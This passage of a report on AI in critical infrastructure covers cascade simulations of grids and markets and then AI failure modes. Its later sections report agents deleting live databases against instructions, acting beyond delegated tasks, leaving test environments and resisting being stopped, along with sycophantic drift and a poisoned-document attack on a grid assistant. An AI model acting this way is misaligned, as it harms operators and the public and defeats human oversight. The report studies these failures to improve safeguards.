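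The output can also get very large. In a grid with 40 lines, there are 80 possible recommendations to connect or disconnect a line. Checking each for four types of unsafe action gives 320 entries before the analyst considers any particular situation. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that the number of possible states grows exponentially, so examining them all is impossible. Forty lines that can each be in or out of service have about 1.1 trillion combinations. However, analysts do not have to list them separately, because a single condition such as "when the remaining lines could not carry the load" covers a huge number of them. Leveson and Thomas also recommend starting with a simple control structure and adding detail later.

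Keeping the documents consistent is still hard work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes this as a burden even for a small system with five components, and proposes software that uses language models for the repetitive parts. That could save time, but engineers who are given a plausible list might be less likely to look for what it missed.

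AI updates are probably the hardest problem. Suppose the supplier of the grid assistant releases a version that recommends several switching actions at once, which the dispatcher can accept with one click. The first action might be safe on its own but make the third one dangerous. The original analysis considered only single actions, so it would not cover this hazard.

STPA links each requirement to an unsafe control action and a hazard, so engineers who know what has changed in a system can see which parts of the analysis are affected. But after a supplier retrains an AI model, nobody may have a complete list of the differences. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a constraint for this situation. The system must detect when an AI's capabilities have outgrown its safeguards, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the AI.

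Harel proposes checking the assumptions of the analysis continuously while the system runs, and switching to a safe mode when they no longer hold. He acknowledges this would make the analysis much more complex. A simpler precaution for the grid company would be to repeat every test after each update, then run the new version for a month without showing its recommendations to dispatchers. Engineers could compare its advice with the old version's and revise the analysis wherever the two differed unexpectedly.

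## Finding cascades with simulation

A hazard analysis can show that a stale reading might lead a dispatcher to disconnect the wrong line, but not how many other lines would then fail or how often a dispatcher would notice the mistake in time. Simulations help answer both questions because researchers can repeat an event thousands of times and change one condition at a time. Researchers can simulate a whole grid or market on a computer. To study operators, they put real people in front of simulated equipment.

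### Removing lines one after another

The simplest grid simulations follow the mechanism of the 2003 blackout. The program disconnects one or more lines, then repeatedly recalculates the power flowing on the others and disconnects any that are overloaded, until nothing is overloaded or the grid splits. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) uses this procedure on a model of the European grid. The model grid could survive the loss of any single line, so the researchers started each cascade with two failures. A grid with 22,000 lines has about 242 million possible pairs, so simulations of large grids usually test only a sample.

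The OPA model is one of the few that researchers have compared with long records of real outages. On each simulated day, it disconnects lines at random. It then adjusts generation and, if necessary, cuts off customers to keep the remaining lines within their limits. Any line that overloads in the process disconnects with a fixed probability, and the model repeats the adjustment until no more lines disconnect. Simulated demand grows by about 2 per cent a year, and after each blackout the model strengthens the lines that failed.

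In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues compared OPA's results with records from western North America. With network models of 1,553 and 2,504 buses (junctions where lines, generators or customers connect), OPA closely matched the recorded sizes of blackouts and the number of lines lost in each. With a more detailed 19,402-bus model of the same grid, OPA matched the records poorly. The detailed model included many branches at the edges of the grid, where a single line supplies everything beyond it. After the researchers reduced the probability that an overloaded line on those branches disconnects to a tenth of its previous value, OPA matched the records again.

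They had a physical reason for lowering the probability, but they chose the size of the reduction to fit the data. The second match is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The episode is also a reason for caution about models that researchers have tested only on small networks. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026), for example, reports results for a standard test grid with 39 buses and 46 lines.

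### How many failures follow each failure

A branching process counts failures without modelling the layout of the grid. Suppose each failure causes *r* more on average, with *r* below 1. One initial failure causes *r* more, those cause *r*², and the expected total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). That is 5 failures at *r* = 0.8 and 20 at *r* = 0.95, so when *r* is close to 1, a small increase adds many failures. Most cascades are shorter than the average. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, which is the usual assumption, 45 per cent of cascades at *r* = 0.8 stop after the first failure.

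*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) estimates *r* from 8,864 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. It treats an outage more than an hour after the previous one as the start of a new cascade, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new stage, because fast automatic equipment usually finishes acting within a minute. Dividing the number of outages in each stage by the number in the stage before gives *r* for that step.

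| Stage | Outages | Ratio to previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial outages | 6,254 | – |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |

Of the 8,864 outages, 2,610 came after the initial stage, so the average *r* is 0.29 and one initial outage leads to about 1.4 in total, counting itself. But *r* rises as a cascade continues and levels off at roughly 0.75, where each outage leads to four in total. Five lines lost at the start of a cascade therefore lead to about seven outages in total, while five lost late in a cascade lead to about 20. The simple formula uses a constant *r* of 0.29, so it makes long cascades look far too rare.

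When Dobson and Carreras let *r* rise from stage to stage, the branching process closely reproduced the recorded distribution of total outages. They had estimated *r* from the same records, so the match doesn't show that the model can predict new data. Their calculations also suggest that reducing *r* early in a cascade does more to prevent large cascades than reducing it later.

In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) found a similar pattern in 14 years of records containing 6,687 cascades. About 84 per cent stopped after the first stage. If each later stage had had the same chance of being the last, fewer than one cascade in ten million would have reached ten stages. Dobson fitted a formula in which the probability of a cascade with *k* stages is proportional to about 1/*k*³. This gives a one in 200 chance of ten or more stages, and a separate fit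 for storms gives about one in 27.

Part of the rise in *r* probably comes from combining cascades that occurred in good and bad weather. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) estimated an *r* of 0.55 for weather-related cascades and 0.13 for the rest. Only 21 per cent of cascades were weather-related, but they made up a growing share of those that continued. Even if *r* stayed constant within each group, the mixture would give values of about 0.22, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.53 for the first four steps, close to those in the table. But the combined *r* could never exceed 0.55, so weather alone does not explain the later values.

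The estimate of 0.55 is doubtful because a storm can bring down unrelated lines within the same hour, and the method counts each outage as a consequence of the one before. Each line failed at an average rate of 8.1 times a year during storms and 1.1 times a year otherwise. If a storm covered all 614 lines in the records and every outage were independent, the chance of another outage within an hour would be 43 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in normal conditions. Most storms cover a smaller area, so the distortion is smaller. The researchers also classed a cascade as weather-related if any of its outages had a weather code, which made longer cascades more likely to be included.

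A basic branching process can also continue forever, but a grid has a finite number of lines. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010) adjusted the estimate of *r* to account for this in *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure*. The method needs much less data than a detailed simulation (*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes*, 2014). But it predicts only how many lines will fail, not which ones, so a utility could not use it to decide where to trim trees.

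### A voltage cascade that line models leave out

OPA and many similar models use DC power flow, a simplified calculation that leaves out reactive power and treats voltage as constant, so they cannot reproduce a cascade driven by high voltage, such as the Iberian blackout. AI tools developed from simulated cascades can have the same limitation. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) uses 30,000 simulated line-overload cascades for each of two test grids to develop a predictor. Such a predictor could predict simulated cascades very accurately and still miss a cascade caused by high voltage.

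Albustami and Taha simulated the voltage mechanism. They adapted a 2,000-bus test grid to resemble Iberia and its links to the rest of Europe, and included the relays at 26 wind and solar plants. Over 48 seconds, they reduced the plants' output by 708 MW, the total reduction recorded in Spain before the first large disconnection. The first plant disconnected after 15.2 seconds, and 14 more followed within two seconds. The table shows the results of changing one condition at a time.

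| Change | Plants lost before the area separated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Separation after 19 seconds, then collapse |
| No reduction in output | 0 | No separation in 100 seconds |
| Plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | 0 | No separation in 100 seconds |
| No overvoltage relays at the plants | 0 | Separation after 84 seconds, but the area survives |
| Voltage at the most exposed plant starts 3 per cent below its relay setting instead of 1 per cent | 4 | Separation after 59 seconds, then collapse |

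The third row supports the expert panel's criticism of Spain's fixed power factor rule. Removing the relays also prevented the cascade, but it would not be a sensible remedy because relays protect the plants' equipment.

The simulation reproduced the mechanism better than the timing. Albustami and Taha had to add equipment that produced 1,600 MVAr of reactive power and make the links to the rest of Europe much weaker. Even then, the first disconnection came after 15 seconds instead of 57, and at a plant representing Seville instead of Granada. The simulated voltage rose by about 10 kV in 48 seconds, while the real voltage at Granada rose by 16–17 kV in roughly a minute. The expert panel's static models accounted for only 3–4 kV of that rise. Something that raised the voltage that day may therefore be missing from both the simulation and the panel's models, or too weak in them. The table is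 better evidence of which conditions mattered than of how many seconds each would have gained.

Albustami and Taha also developed a faster, approximate method that could warn operators before a cascade starts. They applied it to 74 possible events in the simulated grid just before the output reduction. In detailed simulation, 33 of these events made another plant disconnect. The faster method flagged all 33, along with 11 that were safe. They judged its accuracy against their own simulation, so the method could share any gaps in that simulation.

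### Building a market from its traders

In an agent-based model of a market, each simulated trader, usually a simple program rather than AI, follows its own rules, and the traders' orders determine the price. Unfilled orders are listed by price in an order book. Suppose buyers want 100 contracts at $50 and 100 at $49. A sale of 150 contracts fills all the orders at $50 and half of those at $49, so the price falls to $49. If some buyers cancel their orders first, the same sale can push the price down further.

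*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) bases its trader types on the behaviour that Kirilenko and colleagues observed on 6 May 2010. Fundamental traders, who buy or sell for longer-term reasons, act about once a minute and have no limit on their holdings. Market makers act about every 20 seconds and can hold at most 120 contracts, long or short. Once they are 120 contracts long, they stop buying, however far the price has fallen.

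Researchers cannot observe every rule that real traders follow, so they calibrate the model by adjusting its settings until the simulated prices resemble real ones. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) did this for the E-mini market in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, simulating prices to the millisecond. Running the full simulation for every combination of settings would take too long, so they used machine learning to build a surrogate, a faster program that predicts how closely each combination's prices will match real ones.

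Gao and colleagues then added a large seller that imitated the mutual fund's program, and produced a crash similar to the one in 2010. When they repeated the simulation with different settings, the size of the fall depended on the share of trading volume that the program sold, the limit on market makers' holdings, and how often fundamental traders traded. This supports the explanation that a large sale met too few buyers. But they simulated only one security, so they could not test Menkveld and Yueshen's idea that broken links between markets made the crash worse.

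### Several models for one crash

A simulated market can also crash without a large seller. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) describes a model with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones. Crashes occur in the model when fast traders leave a wide gap between buying and selling prices and place many sell orders at once, while slow traders are mostly trying to buy. Fast traders' order cancellations also affect how often crashes happen and how long they last.

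*Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016) identifies a possible weakness in this model. Most of its traders set their prices from past prices rather than the current order book, which may weaken the connection between the model's settings and the prices it produces. Models with and without a large seller can both produce a sudden fall and recovery, so resemblance to the price chart is weak evidence for either. Records of who traded, and in what order, are a stricter test, and they show, for example, that a large seller was active on 6 May 2010.

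Grid models can also fit the same data with different settings. Carreras and colleagues found several combinations of settings that matched the western North American data reasonably well. Because utilities rarely publish detailed records of which lines failed in an event, *Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (2026) proposes searching for sets of failed lines that match the power lost in each region. If two sets fit equally well, a planner who studies only one may strengthen the wrong line.

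### Language models as traders

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models traded a single position, then simulated a market with hundreds of AI agents that behaved the same way. All three models sold the whole position after one fake headline. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

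AI agents could also deepen a crash they didn't cause. In a simulated crash about the size of the one in 2010, adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell increased the drop from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. In real markets, the effect would depend on the size of the agents' positions compared with everyone else's, so we can infer little from the number 400.

The same simulations tested safeguards. The price bands that US exchanges use did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Two other controls removed both the headline crash and the extra fall. One froze the agents' orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other was a strict loss limit enforced outside the model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for AI trading agents, and none described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model.

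Other simulations suggest that language models can make prices more accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced "noise traders", whose orders do not reflect what an asset is worth, with language models. As the share of language models grew, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. Models that traded more aggressively against a mispricing corrected it better. The traders' agreement helped when they shared accurate information.

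Agreement is dangerous when the shared information is wrong. Wang and Saxena cite research by Ross and colleagues in which language models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike. They also cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The ten mostly repeated each other's errors, many of which would have cancelled out among independent forecasters.

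Language models can also create bubbles without false news. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes a market made up only of AI traders, some of which gave rising prices as their reason for buying. Prompts designed to suppress such habits made the bubbles much smaller. However, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) concludes that AI traders are not reliable substitutes for people in a simulation.

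The simulations give good reason to expect language models to herd. Whether this destabilises prices depends largely on how good their shared information is and whether they sell into a falling market. Their instructions and the limits on their orders can change the result.

### Advice in a simulated control room

A grid or market model usually reduces an operator to a delay or a simple rule. Experiments can show how people use the information on their screens. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in four groups of 23. The group with the least support received all the alarms, unsorted, and the group with the most had an AI system to help with decisions. Comparing the groups can show how each kind of support affects performance and workload.

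With 23 people in each group, only large effects stand out clearly. In an invented example, 7 of 23 people without AI support miss a critical alarm, compared with 2 of 23 with it. The error rate falls from 30 to 9 per cent, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven.

Researchers have to give people bad advice to measure whether they follow it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this with emergency medical decisions, which have some of the time pressure of a control room. Each participant worked through 12 short cases: three without AI, three with a display of information from a simulated AI, and six with both the display and recommendations. Nine of the recommendations were correct and three were deliberately wrong. The researchers wanted enough errors to detect excessive reliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the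 system. They placed the errors in borderline cases to keep them realistic, so the results are weaker evidence of how people would respond to an obvious mistake.

The overall error rate also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose operators make the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time without AI, 8 per cent of the time with correct advice and 50 per cent of the time with wrong advice. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, their overall error rate is 18.5 per cent, only slightly lower than without it. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the rate is 8.4 per cent. An experiment therefore needs to report separate error rates for correct and wrong advice, because a single average would apply only to an AI with the same accuracy.

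Even separate rates may not carry over to everyday work. If a real assistant were wrong once in 400 recommendations, a participant would need to review 1,200 to see three errors on average. Researchers therefore have to make errors much more common, which gives participants more reason to be suspicious. Participants may also look for faults because they know they are in an experiment. A laboratory test may therefore underestimate how often experienced operators follow bad advice. It may also overestimate this, because student participants lack the knowledge that helps a dispatcher recognise a bad recommendation.

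### Faults and drills in working organisations

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault in a running system to see how it responds. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program, for example, shuts down the company's servers at random. Testing the real system can reveal interactions that a modeller might leave out. Engineers usually begin with a small fault, limit what it can affect and prepare a way to stop the test. If AWS had slowed one Enactor while the others worked normally, it might have discovered the race condition before October 2025. The fault left the system unable to repair itself, so it would have been safer to run this test on a separate copy first.

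Exercises can test people in a similar way. A grid company could send live data to a training room, freeze the alarms there, and time how long the operators take to notice, while another team runs the real grid. Participants would be less likely to expect a fault if the exercise were unannounced and held on an ordinary shift. A robotaxi company could send its remote assistants several hundred recorded requests at once, while holding back enough staff to help real cars. The test would show how quickly the queue grows and whether anyone has the authority to suspend the service.

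These tests are only a partial remedy because the most serious faults are too dangerous to inject. No grid operator can disconnect three major lines on a hot afternoon to see whether the region loses power. But a drill can measure something engineers would otherwise have to guess when they run a simulation. If operators in a drill take 20 minutes to notice frozen alarms, engineers can put that delay into a grid model and calculate how many more lines would fail before anyone sheds load.

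## Failure modes to expect from AI in infrastructure

Most of the AI used to run infrastructure in late 2026 advises operators rather than acting on its own. An advisory tool does harm only if people follow its bad advice or miss something because they relied on it, whereas a tool that acts can do harm before anyone checks. In practice the two kinds overlap, because a tool whose advice is nearly always accepted works much like one that acts.

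### What is in use in late 2026

The FAA's new planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is a prominent example of AI in infrastructure. Air Space Intelligence is building it under a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). Airlines and the FAA often plan with different data, so conflicts between flights may not appear until the aircraft are taxiing or in the air. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and suggests routes and departure times. Davis explains in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it predicts congestion with machine learning and does not use generative AI.

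SMART, the FAA's AI-supported airspace planning tool, only makes recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that SMART cannot take control of aircraft, that FAA staff review every recommendation, and that local managers can reject its scheduling suggestions. The tool is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety.

The FAA started using SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll" the tool, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Seven weeks later, on 10 November, the FAA extended it to all 22 en route centres. Lawmakers had asked the agency to suspend it because of concerns about testing and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Aircraft operators had also worried about the pace, and an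 FAA adviser said it was unusual to hear industry tell the agency, "You're going too fast", according to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*.

The FAA says the Washington trial helped reroute about 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day. Even if none of the changes caused a problem, 180 is too few to rule out occasional harmful ones. If one suggestion in 60 were harmful, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that all 180 were good.

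Electricity companies use AI mainly to forecast demand and renewable output and to spot failing equipment, and leave the decisions to people or conventional software. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of a generative AI tool that reads reports of equipment outages. AI comes closer to acting automatically in trading, where in 2023 the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type in which AI adjusts how long an order waits before it can trade. But a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that only 2 per cent of AI uses in UK financial services made decisions fully autonomously. AI agents have spread since that survey, most visibly at cloud companies such as Amazon.

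*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches four kinds of human oversight to infrastructure tasks. AI could act alone on tasks too fast for people, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds. People would supervise it in steady operation and approve each important step when restoring service. In a crisis, they would set its goals and limits. This scheme is a sensible starting point, but a single event can require all four kinds of oversight. Spain's grid went from steady operation to a cascade too fast for people, and then to restoration, within one afternoon.

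### Persuasive wrong advice

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical grid assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that appears to follow procedure. An operator short of time accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which makes the mistake harder to contain.

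Engineers can be misled without an attacker, as happened in Amazon's retail business when one was misled by an outdated wiki page. A language model can also explain a bad recommendation as fluently as a good one, so a well-written explanation is little evidence that the advice is right.

The evidence for this failure mode is fairly strong. Experiments on automation bias go back decades, though few have tested professional operators using language models. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents and found 152 in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later work or other people. In one, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government with invented references, which an outside academic found only after publication; a dispatcher would have much less time to check for such errors.

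One countermeasure is to test every proposed switching action with conventional power-flow software, which does not share the language model's errors. This takes time and requires an accurate model of the grid, which MISO lacked for much of the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. Overall accuracy figures are less useful because staff still need a way to recognise which suggestions are wrong. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* reports Bryan Bedford's claim of about 96 per cent confidence for the suppliers' airspace models, which may mean that four suggestions in 100 are unsound.

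### Similar behaviour from shared models

Companies that use the same model may make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten grid companies each have an assistant that gives bad advice in 1 per cent of heatwaves. If the errors are independent, three or more companies receive bad advice in about one heatwave in 8,800. If all ten use one model and it fails for all of them together, they all receive bad advice in one heatwave in 100. Each company is as likely to receive bad advice as before, but neighbouring grids can no longer count on each other for help.

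The best evidence that AI systems can fail together comes from simulated markets in which language models sold together after a fake headline. Evidence from working infrastructure is weak. Thapa and colleagues warn that one compromised model, document collection or update could affect many operators at once, but they say the evidence on how AI failures spread between systems is sparse.

Using different models would reduce the risk, but a second model costs money to buy and test, and it may share much of the first one's training data. SMART is also useful partly because all 22 centres plan from the same forecast, so separate forecasts could bring back the conflicts it is meant to prevent. A cheaper precaution may be to keep one independent forecast alongside the shared one and alert staff when the two disagree widely, although staff would then have to investigate some false alarms.

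### Actions beyond the task

An agent may treat a destructive action as an ordinary step towards its goal, especially if its permissions allow it. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent at the software company PocketOS that was doing a routine task with an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also gave the agent control over live data, and it deleted the company's main database and backups in about nine seconds. An agent made by Replit deleted a live database even though the user had told it to change nothing.

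In 261 of the 695 incidents, the AI system acted beyond what the user had delegated, making this the most common failure. Some cases were minor, such as an image tool that changed a student's face when she wanted a more professional photograph. In 2026, agents from several AI companies also left their test environments and reached outside systems. It is therefore well established that agents exceed their tasks in software, but less clear how often they would do so when controlling physical equipment, since none of these incidents involved an agent switching power lines or directing aircraft.

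Telling an agent what not to do is weak protection because its other instructions can outweigh the prohibition. Thapa and colleagues recommend limits that the agent cannot change, such as narrow permissions, isolation from other systems and human approval for important actions. The main drawback is the time people must spend reviewing requests. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 3 per cent need approval, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each request will need five hours a day. With more agents, requests could pile up as they did for Waymo's remote assistants.

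### Unclear handover to people

People may have to take over during an action as well as approve it beforehand. In 42 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, an attempt to stop a system or hand its work to a person failed. The incident closest to infrastructure involved an Australian telecommunications company, whose incident-management bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. In another 60 incidents, the problem was visible but there was no time to intervene, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous systems. Because these are publicised failures, they show that handovers go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often.

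Sharma and Pursiainen suggest that systems may need to switch between kinds of oversight as conditions change. These switches could confuse operators. If an agent needs approval during repairs but only supervision afterwards, an operator who misses the switch may keep waiting for approval requests that the agent no longer sends.

Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the whole time from unsafe behaviour to containment, not just how quickly software detects a problem. Suppose an alert takes 10 seconds to appear, an operator needs 60 seconds to check it, a manager takes 90 seconds to decide, and disconnecting the agent takes 20 seconds. A detector that responds in one second would cut nine seconds from the three-minute total, while letting the operator disconnect the agent without the manager's approval would cut 90.

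Operators who have the authority to stop an AI agent also need a stop control that works without the agent's cooperation, and enough trained staff to take over its work. Those staff may have little to do on most days, which makes their jobs easy to cut from the budget. Operators will also stop some agents unnecessarily, and stopping one halfway through a task can leave equipment in an unsafe state.

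### Repeated or half-finished actions after an outage

A lost connection can also interrupt an agent partway through a task, and the agent may have no record of whether its last action succeeded. Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical example of a hospital's purchasing agent that orders supplies just before an outage. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. When the connection returns, the agent's records show the task as unfinished, so it may order again. On a grid, an agent might complete two of three switching steps before losing its connection, then attempt the third an hour later, when a repair crew is working on the line.

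The standard way to prevent duplicate orders is for the agent to give each order a unique number and reuse it when it tries again, so that the supplier's computer can ignore the repeat. This works only while the supplier keeps the number. If its system deletes numbers after 12 hours, it will treat a repeat after a day-long outage like Microsoft's as a new order. The number also doesn't show whether the original approval is still valid.

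Most of the evidence for this failure mode comes from incidents involving conventional software, such as when repeated requests overloaded AWS in October 2025. More organisations may soon be exposed to it, because on 17 November 2025 Microsoft began offering some customers an agent that has its own identity and memory and follows up on recurring work.

Organisations could let agents restart with read-only access to records, and restore their other permissions once staff have checked which actions the agents had completed. A hospital, for example, would avoid a duplicate order but might wait longer for urgent supplies. Staff also need a way to restrict an agent without relying on the agent's sign-in service, since one failure could disable both the agent and the means of restricting it.

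### Loss of operators' skill

Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies to advice as well as automatic control. A traffic manager who accepts SMART's routes for two years will have less practice at planning around a storm without it. SMART runs in the cloud, so a network failure during a storm could force the manager to plan routes manually.

Some of the best evidence about AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. Changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, because the study was not a randomised trial. The evidence on infrastructure operators comes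 mainly from older automation.

Regular practice without the tool is the obvious remedy. A centre that worked without SMART on one day in 30 would give up about 3 per cent of the time and fuel savings. It could lose less by choosing quiet days, but traffic managers would then get no practice with storms, so simulator sessions would have to cover those.

### Behaviour that changes with a model update

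A supplier can change a model without changing what the operator sees on screen. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The update had passed the company's tests. A similar change in a grid assistant could make it more likely to agree with whatever the dispatcher already believed, and a test that checked only its calculations would miss this.

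An AI agent's behaviour can also drift without an update, because the agent carries information from one task to the next. In an office experiment, customers gradually persuaded an AI agent running a vending business to give goods away until the business ran out of money. Wang and colleagues count 56 cases of drift, most of them in systems with little autonomy. There is good evidence that behaviour changes, but it comes from consumer products and office experiments rather than control rooms.

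An infrastructure company can insist on a fixed version of an AI system, test each new version and keep the old one ready as a fallback. This delays security fixes as well as unwanted changes, and the supplier may eventually stop supporting the old version. Regularly clearing an agent's memory limits drift but also erases useful information about unfinished work.

### Data centres that disconnect together

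AI also affects the grid through its demand for electricity. On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, an area with many data centres. Automatic equipment tried to restore the line several times, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres, although the utility had not disconnected any of them.

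Backup power systems at the data centres caused the drop in demand. NERC explained in its January 2025 incident review that some of them counted voltage dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. Staff then had to reconnect them by hand. Each system protected its own computers, but together they removed more demand than a large nuclear reactor could supply. This raised the grid's frequency slightly and its voltage more noticeably, and grid operators switched off capacitors to bring the voltage down. Load shedding in Spain raised the voltage in much the same way.

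These data centres ran many kinds of software, and the event would have happened without AI. AI is relevant because it is increasing the size and number of data centres. This failure mode is the best supported in the section because engineers have already measured it on a real grid.

Data centres could stay connected through more voltage dips, or switch to backup power at different moments and return gradually. Their owners would have to accept more battery wear and a slightly higher risk to expensive computers, mainly for the benefit of other grid users. In September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending better studies of large loads and clearer requirements for how they behave during faults. Grid companies had to reply but did not have to follow the recommendations. NERC's standards also did not cover most data centre owners, who control the settings.

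### Two ways to classify AI failures

The CSIRO review by Thapa and colleagues sorts published research into five dimensions of security risk. Wang and colleagues started from incidents and identified 12 ways in which the interaction between a person and an agent breaks down. The table shows roughly how the two classifications correspond.

| CSIRO dimension | What it covers | Research sources | Closest failures in the incident taxonomy |
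|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities for attackers and defenders | 157 | None |
| Infiltration pathways | Compromised data, models and suppliers | 65 | Unclear origin of information, in part |
| Cross-system propagation | Failures that spread between systems | 23 | Undetected errors, in part |
| Control authority | Who really controls the outcome | 40 | Limited visibility, actions beyond the task, late or failed intervention, dependency |
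| Response capacity | Ability to detect, contain and recover | 35 | Failures that nobody can repair, in part |

The CSIRO review and the incident taxonomy overlap most on control, which suggests that the problem is not just a product of one method. The CSIRO review is more useful to someone protecting a network because it includes attackers, suppliers and links between companies. But it counts publications, so finding 157 papers about new capabilities and 23 about cascades does not show that new capabilities are the bigger danger. The incident taxonomy is more useful to someone designing an approval screen. It is weaker on infrastructure because many of its incidents involve chatbots and consumer products, and a utility may never report a failure that it contained.

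Wang and colleagues also found all 12 categories of failure at both low and high autonomy, so giving an agent less freedom does not remove any of them. It can still reduce the damage, because a wrong answer is usually easier to correct than a deleted database.

### Official guidance

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners published voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies advised infrastructure owners to use AI only where its benefits justify the risks, to keep people responsible for decisions, and to plan for AI failures. They also advised against relying on language models for safety decisions.

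The EU's AI Act is binding and goes further. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, AI that serves as a safety component in electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure will need effective human oversight and, where relevant, limits that it cannot override. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act still permits fully automated operation. They find more technical detail in the international standards document ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers whether people can observe a system and take control of it in time.

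Financial authorities worry most that firms will behave alike and rely on the same suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and make market shocks worse. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, set out ways to monitor dependence on a few AI suppliers. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks.

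Much of this guidance describes what a good system should be like without explaining how to run one, which Thapa and colleagues call a gap between principles and procedures. A dispatcher told to "maintain human oversight" cannot tell from that instruction when to disconnect an assistant or who will do its work afterwards. Officials seem to recognise that more is needed. At a conference in November 2026, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture was still asking for "some kind of guardrails", according to MeriTalk.

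### New failures or faster old ones

Most of these failure modes have already occurred in systems without AI. Operators took silent alarms to mean nothing was wrong in 2003, programs traded against each other in 2010, and FirstEnergy's backup server failed in the same way as the main one. On this view, AI mainly speeds up familiar failures, and familiar remedies such as independent checks and hard limits should work.

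Thapa and colleagues accept part of this argument and describe many risks as inherited or intensified. But they consider some developments qualitatively new, including decisions too fast for people to oversee. Speed is a weak example, because relays and trading programs acted too fast for human oversight long before modern AI. A stronger example is that an attacker can now influence a control decision by changing an ordinary document that an assistant reads. Another is agents that choose their own steps, as Kiro does. Old remedies can limit the damage from these risks, but engineers will need new ways to find the failures.

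AI may also prevent failures. The hydrogen tool that Flehmig and colleagues discuss is meant to warn operators early. AI can find security weaknesses too. Rob Karas of CISA said that an AI tool had found a way to run commands on a web application his team was testing. He said three testers with 60 years' experience between them could not work out how. Finding a weakness before an attacker does is valuable, but engineers may struggle to fix something they cannot explain.

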